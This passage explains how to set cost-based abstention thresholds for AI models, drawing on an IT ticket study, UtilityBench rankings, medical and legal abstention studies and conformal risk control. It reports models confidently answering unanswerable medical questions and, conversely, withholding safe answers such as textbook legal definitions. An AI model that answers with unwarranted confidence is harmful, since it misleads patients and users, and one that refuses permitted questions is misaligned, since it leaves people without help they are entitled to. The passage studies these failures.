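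These figures are illustrative, and real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table shows the threshold a developer would choose in each case, with the resulting score per 1,000 questions in brackets. The scores are for the assistant in the earlier worked case (d' = 1.5, with 60% of candidate answers right) and count the gain from a right answer as 1.

| Question | True cost ratio | Estimate half the true ratio | Correct estimate | Estimate twice the true ratio |
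|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1 | 33% (361) | 50% (381) | 67% (358) |
| Legal citation | 9 | 82% (55) | 90% (104) | 95% (80) |
| Drug dose | 48 | 96% (−8) | 98% (14) | 99% (9) |

The trivia threshold moves the most, but the score hardly changes. The dose threshold moves by only one or two percentage points, yet at 96% the assistant does more harm than good. In both high-stakes cases, underestimating the ratio is worse than overestimating it, so a developer who is unsure should lean towards the higher ratio.

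Even with the correct ratio, this assistant would answer only 36 of the 1,000 dose questions. A better threshold can't help it much, and the developer would gain far more by letting it look up doses.

### A worked example from an IT help desk

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies most of the procedure to 47,837 IT support requests, each in one of eight categories. Gupta set the cost at 0 for automatically sending a ticket to the right team, 1 for passing it to a person, and 5 for sending it to the wrong team. Compared with passing the ticket to a person, a right routing gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, so the threshold for automatic routing is an 80% chance of being right. These costs are illustrative, and Gupta advises organisations to measure their own.

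Gupta trained a simple word-frequency classifier on 33,486 tickets. He compared five thresholds on another 4,784 tickets and chose 0.60, which had the lowest cost. He then tested it on the remaining 9,567 tickets. The table shows the test results for all five thresholds.

| Threshold | Tickets routed automatically | Share of those routed correctly | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
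| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The lowest-cost threshold was 0.60 rather than 0.80 because the classifier was underconfident. The table implies that it was right on about 85% of the tickets it gave a probability between 0.60 and 0.70, above the 80% break-even point, but on only about 73% of those between 0.50 and 0.60. Applying the formula's 80% threshold to the uncorrected probabilities would have cost 0.556 per ticket, 18% more than the threshold chosen from data.

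Getting the costs wrong mattered less here. When Gupta doubled the cost of a wrong routing to 10, the best threshold on the calibration tickets rose to 0.71. But at the original cost of 5, using a threshold of 0.70 instead of 0.60 costs only about 5% more. The chosen policy beat both routing everything and routing nothing in 14 of 16 combinations of costs.

Gupta also tested four language models, all small or old by late 2026, on 1,000 of the test tickets. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5 with three examples per category, chose the right category for 47.7%. This isn't a fair test of ability, because the models saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of categories such as "Miscellaneous". After recalibration, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt never reached 80% confidence, so the procedure sensibly passed all their tickets to a person.

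Recalibration couldn't make the models' confidence more informative. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on only 45.9% of them. Recalibration lowered the 100% to 48%, which is close to its actual accuracy but still the same for every ticket.

Haiku was the exception, routing 19 of the 1,000 tickets, all correctly. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 82% to 100%, and the lower end is barely above the break-even point. A developer who wanted to confirm that accuracy met the 98% threshold for drug doses would need far more than 19 correct answers without an error.

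The ticket study assumes that people always route correctly. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) includes the reviewer's own errors in the cost of passing a case on. If the help desk's staff misrouted 10% of tickets at a cost of 5 each, passing a ticket on would cost 1.5 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 80% to 70%.

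### A cost for every question

A help desk can use one set of costs because its tickets are much alike. In UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues instead gave each of 15,000 questions its own error cost. Half the questions have answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law, finance and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench and call for abstaining.

Language models estimated the costs by comparison. A judge model saw four questions at a time and imagined an ordinary adult relying on a definite but wrong answer to each. It then picked the questions where the error would do the most and the least harm. Two models judged each set of four, and others joined in when they disagreed. Lei and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these choices, which gave every question a position on one scale:

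L = 2 × exp(η − median η)

Here η is the question's fitted severity. For the median question, a wrong answer loses twice as much as a right one gains. This ratio ranges from 0.07 to 105 across questions and averages 5.1.

To check the judges, 25 postgraduate students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the models' ranking, and the two also agreed somewhat within individual datasets. This agreement covers only the order of the costs, not their size. Lei and colleagues chose the median of 2 because people often weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. If they had chosen 4, the threshold for a question that now has a cost of 9 would be 84% instead of 70%.

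The penalty for a needless abstention was 2 points on every question, whether a nurse needed a dose or someone wanted the name of a cocktail. Guessing is therefore always best on an answerable question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 2 points or less, and half of all the questions in the benchmark have error penalties that low.

### From accuracy to utility

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum: five GPT models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, three Gemini Flash models, three DeepSeek models, two each from the Claude, Qwen, GLM and MiMo families, and Kimi K2.6. The researchers prompted each model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident.

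The main score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 for the worst possible performance to 1 for the best. It is based on the average points per question as the developer lets through a growing share of the model's responses and replaces the rest with abstentions. In the main comparison, a model's answers were let through before its abstentions, with no further ranking by confidence. The table gives each model's rank among the 20 in brackets.

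| Model | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% (1st) | 62% | 0.730 (14th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% (2nd) | 87% | 0.813 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% (3rd) | 82% | 0.779 (4th) |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% (5th) | 74% | 0.717 (17th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% (7th) | 76% | 0.668 (19th) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% (10th) | 92% | 0.823 (1st) |
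| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61% (14th) | 90% | 0.820 (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55% (20th) | 87% | 0.751 (10th) |

Sol answered the most questions correctly, but it also answered 38% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Lei and colleagues found that Sol did better in fields where errors had minor consequences, and that Gemini's caution became an advantage as the consequences became more serious.

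The individual costs explain less of the new ranking than this suggests. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between UtilityAUC and accuracy on answerable questions is only 0.18. The published rates also give each model's total number of wrong answers, including answers to unanswerable questions. Ranking the models by that total, with every error counted equally, gives a correlation with UtilityAUC of 0.91. Most of the change in ranking therefore comes from counting errors at all, not from weighting them. The rest of the scoring does affect some models, such as Sol, which ranks 19th for avoiding errors but 14th in utility.

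The ranking also depends on the penalty for abstaining. When Lei and colleagues varied this penalty, the order of the models changed little between 0.5 and 4 but substantially from 16 upwards. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked near the top when needless abstentions carried no penalty and fell as the penalty increased, while Sol rose. An operator with no staff to handle unanswered questions could therefore reasonably prefer Sol.

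Turning on reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points in the four models tested, but it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones by 9 to 24 points. UtilityAUC rose by about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by 0.06 for MiMo V2.5 and hardly changed for the other two.

Lei and colleagues asked four models to weigh the consequences themselves, which would spare developers from estimating costs. Three of the models did worse than with the plain instruction to answer only when confident, and Qwen3.7 Plus fell from 0.768 to 0.666. Ranking responses by the model's stated confidence worked better, raising UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07 in all five models tested. These results, together with the earlier evidence that models rarely follow a stated threshold, favour setting the costs by hand and applying the threshold outside the model.

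### Evidence from medicine and law

Medical questions need a high threshold for answering, but models seldom behave as if they had one. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain", described as a safety-critical decision. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the options. A model that can't see the question has little reason to be 90% sure of any option, so this is good evidence of a very lax criterion. The experiment doesn't measure sensitivity, because abstaining was always correct.

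Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, took questions from medical licensing exams and a clinical question bank and had GPT-4.1-mini remove details needed for the answer. They gave models the complete and incomplete versions of each question, with and without an option to abstain. They measured uncertainty by how many answer options a model needed for a 90% chance of including the right one. Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty much more than removing the details did. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and larger models made little difference.

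Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain makes models safer. But part of the effect is built into the test, because a model can't choose an option that isn't there, and adding one increases the number of possible answers. Comparing complete and incomplete questions that both offer the option is more informative, since a sensitive model would abstain much more often on the incomplete ones. Abstention was generally highest on incomplete questions with the option, as it should be, but missing details had only a small effect, which suggests that sensitivity was poor.

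The wording of the abstention option also affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions with no right answer among the choices. The models abstained less often when the option admitted uncertainty than when it rejected the listed choices, and even less often when it asked for help. Given one wrong answer and the option to ask for help, they asked for help 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. A hospital that wants its assistant to call a pharmacist therefore can't assume that a threshold measured with "none of the above" will apply.

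Lei and colleagues' published examples show how different error costs affect medical and legal questions. One question, with an error cost of 14.6, asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands but doesn't give a diagnosis. Sol recommended propranolol, while Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained, which counted as correct. A similar question with enough information to answer would have a threshold of 81%.

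A threshold can also be too strict for some legal questions. UtilityBench includes 1,000 questions from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. When asked what makes a piece of evidence hearsay, Sol gave the standard definition and Gemini abstained. The error cost was 4.8, so an assistant only needed to be 48% sure to answer. With a threshold strict enough for citations to court cases, an assistant would also withhold textbook definitions that a law student could safely use.

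### Whose costs count

The thresholds in the three cases above depend on an unstated choice about whose losses to include. If the drug-dose case counted only the nurse, who is the user, a wrong answer might waste ten minutes on checking and a right one might save five. The ratio would then be 2 and the threshold 67%. The threshold is 98% because the calculation also includes the patient, who never used the assistant. A false legal citation likewise wastes the time of the court and the other side. If they lose another three hours between them, the ratio doubles to 18 and the threshold rises from 90% to 95%.

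The operator, the business that offers the assistant, pays for staff to handle unanswered questions and may lose customers who find the assistant unhelpful, but it may never hear about the harm from a wrong answer. If it chose the threshold alone, it would tend to set it too low. The model's developer may have the opposite incentive in medicine, where one widely reported death could hurt it more than thousands of needless abstentions.

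Lei and colleagues combine two of these viewpoints. They base the penalty for an error on the harm to an ordinary adult who relies on the answer, and the penalty for needless abstention on the extra work for customer support. This is reasonable for a public chatbot. However, an error does less harm to a pharmacist who checks every dose than the judges assumed, and getting no answer may do much more harm to a parent alone with a sick child at night.

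A fair starting point is to add up all the losses, whoever bears them. The operator can then lower the threshold for a group of users only if it has evidence that they catch errors, not merely because the terms of service require them to.

### Why one threshold per domain may be too coarse

Costs vary widely within a field. Suppose half of the questions to a medical assistant are harmless, such as which organ makes insulin, with a cost ratio of 1, and half are about doses, with a ratio of 48. The average ratio is 24.5, so the best single threshold is about 96%. With the same d' and base rate as before, the assistant scores 36 points per 1,000 questions at that threshold and 198 with separate thresholds of 50% and 98%. Nearly all of the gain comes from answering the harmless questions.

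The same confidence score can also correspond to different accuracy within a single field. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that both the calibration of models' uncertainty estimates and how well those estimates separate right answers from wrong ones vary with clinical specialty and question type. A 90% confidence threshold could therefore let through answers that are right, for example, 95% of the time in one specialty and 80% in another.

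Setting a separate threshold for every question would require estimating the cost of an error on each one before anyone knows how the user will act on the answer. It is more practical to group questions into a few bands by error cost and set one threshold per band. If the highest cost in a band is four times the lowest, every cost in the band is within a factor of two of the band's geometric mean. Six such bands would cover the range of error costs in UtilityBench. The developer would still need enough labelled questions to check calibration in each band, and the highest-cost band will often have the fewest.

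### Capping the error rate

Some organisations would rather promise a maximum error rate than put a price on errors. Conformal risk control sets a threshold that keeps the error rate among the answers given below a chosen cap, α. It makes no assumption about the shape of the evidence curves. In the version described by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, the developer starts with calibration questions that have known answers and tries the strictest threshold first. The method calculates the error rate among the n answers above the threshold and adds a safety margin:

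√[ln(2/δ)/(2n)]

If the total is no more than α, the threshold passes and the developer tries the next one down. The developer stops at the first failure and keeps the lowest threshold that passed. The chance that this threshold breaks the cap on new questions of the same kind is at most δ, which Kotte sets at 10%.

Because of the margin, stricter caps require more answers. With 1,000 answers above the threshold, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a 10% cap allows an observed error rate of at most 6.1%. With fewer than 150 answers, a 10% cap can't be certified even if none are wrong. A 2% cap would need at least 3,745 answers without an error. Kotte also tests margins that account for how much the errors vary, and one of these would need only 351.

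No amount of data helps if the model is wrong too often. If its error rate on all questions is μ and the cap is lower, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. The assistant in the worked case gets 40% of questions wrong, so a 10% cap forces it to abstain on at least a third. That minimum assumes that it withholds only wrong answers. With a d' of 1.5, it would have to abstain on about 61%.

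Kotte tried the method on six open models and eight datasets, with tasks such as extracting names from text, filling in data fields and answering factual questions. At error caps of 5% to 20%, the best version certified a threshold in 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and cap. Most failures came on tasks where the models' error rates were far above the cap. Over five splits of the data, the error rate on the test questions exceeded the cap for only one of 409 certified thresholds.

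### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers only questions like those used for calibration. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts, or from trivia to questions typed into Google. The error rate exceeded the 10% cap in 14 of 16 cases. In the other two, the model abstained on almost everything.

The cap again failed in 14 of 16 cases when the threshold was adjusted after each observed error. A monitor that also learned whether the withheld answers were right never broke the cap. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the answers it gives, and the questions can change in any way, no method can both answer some questions and guarantee the cap. An operator who wants the guarantee to hold when the users change therefore has to keep checking a sample of the withheld answers.

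A system can also meet a cap on its overall error rate while having a high error rate on rare questions. Singh and colleagues studied a related method that produces a set of possible labels for each case and guarantees that 90% of the sets will include the right one. They used 15 datasets on subjects such as fraud and disease, with ordinary classifiers instead of language models. The method can meet its guarantee even when the sets include the right label in 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. Calibrating each class separately raised the percentage for the rare class by an average of 62 points. A medical assistant could likewise meet a 5% cap overall while getting a quarter of its answers about doses wrong, so it needs separate calibration for those questions.

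### Setting the cap from the costs

In an appendix, Kotte proposes setting the cap at the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error, but gives no derivation. If an error costs ten times as much as abstaining, the cap would be 10%.

That ratio is the right limit for the chance that an individual answer is wrong. Under Chow's rule, the assistant should answer as long as that chance is below 10%. The cap instead limits the average error rate over all the answers given, most of which are less likely to be wrong than the borderline ones. An assistant whose error rate reaches the cap is worth no more than one that never answers, as the earlier example of nine right answers for each wrong one showed.

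In the ticket data, passing a ticket on costs 1 and a wrong routing costs 5, so the proposed cap on the error rate is 20%. The classifier's error rate without any threshold is 15.3%, so the rule would let it route everything, at a cost of 0.763 per ticket. The threshold of 0.60 that Gupta chose lowers this to 0.472, with an average error rate of 5%.

The safety margin can hide the problem. In the worked case with a cost ratio of 9, the best policy has an average error rate of 5%. With 1,000 answers above the threshold, a 10% cap allows an observed error rate of up to 6.1%, which happens to be close to that 5%. More calibration data shrinks the margin, so the assistant answers more questions and its benefit falls towards zero.

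A developer who knows the costs of errors should set the threshold from them and measure the resulting average error rate. If a contract or regulator also caps that rate, the developer can use conformal risk control to test whether the threshold meets the cap. If it doesn't, the developer has to raise the threshold above the level the costs alone justify, or improve the model.
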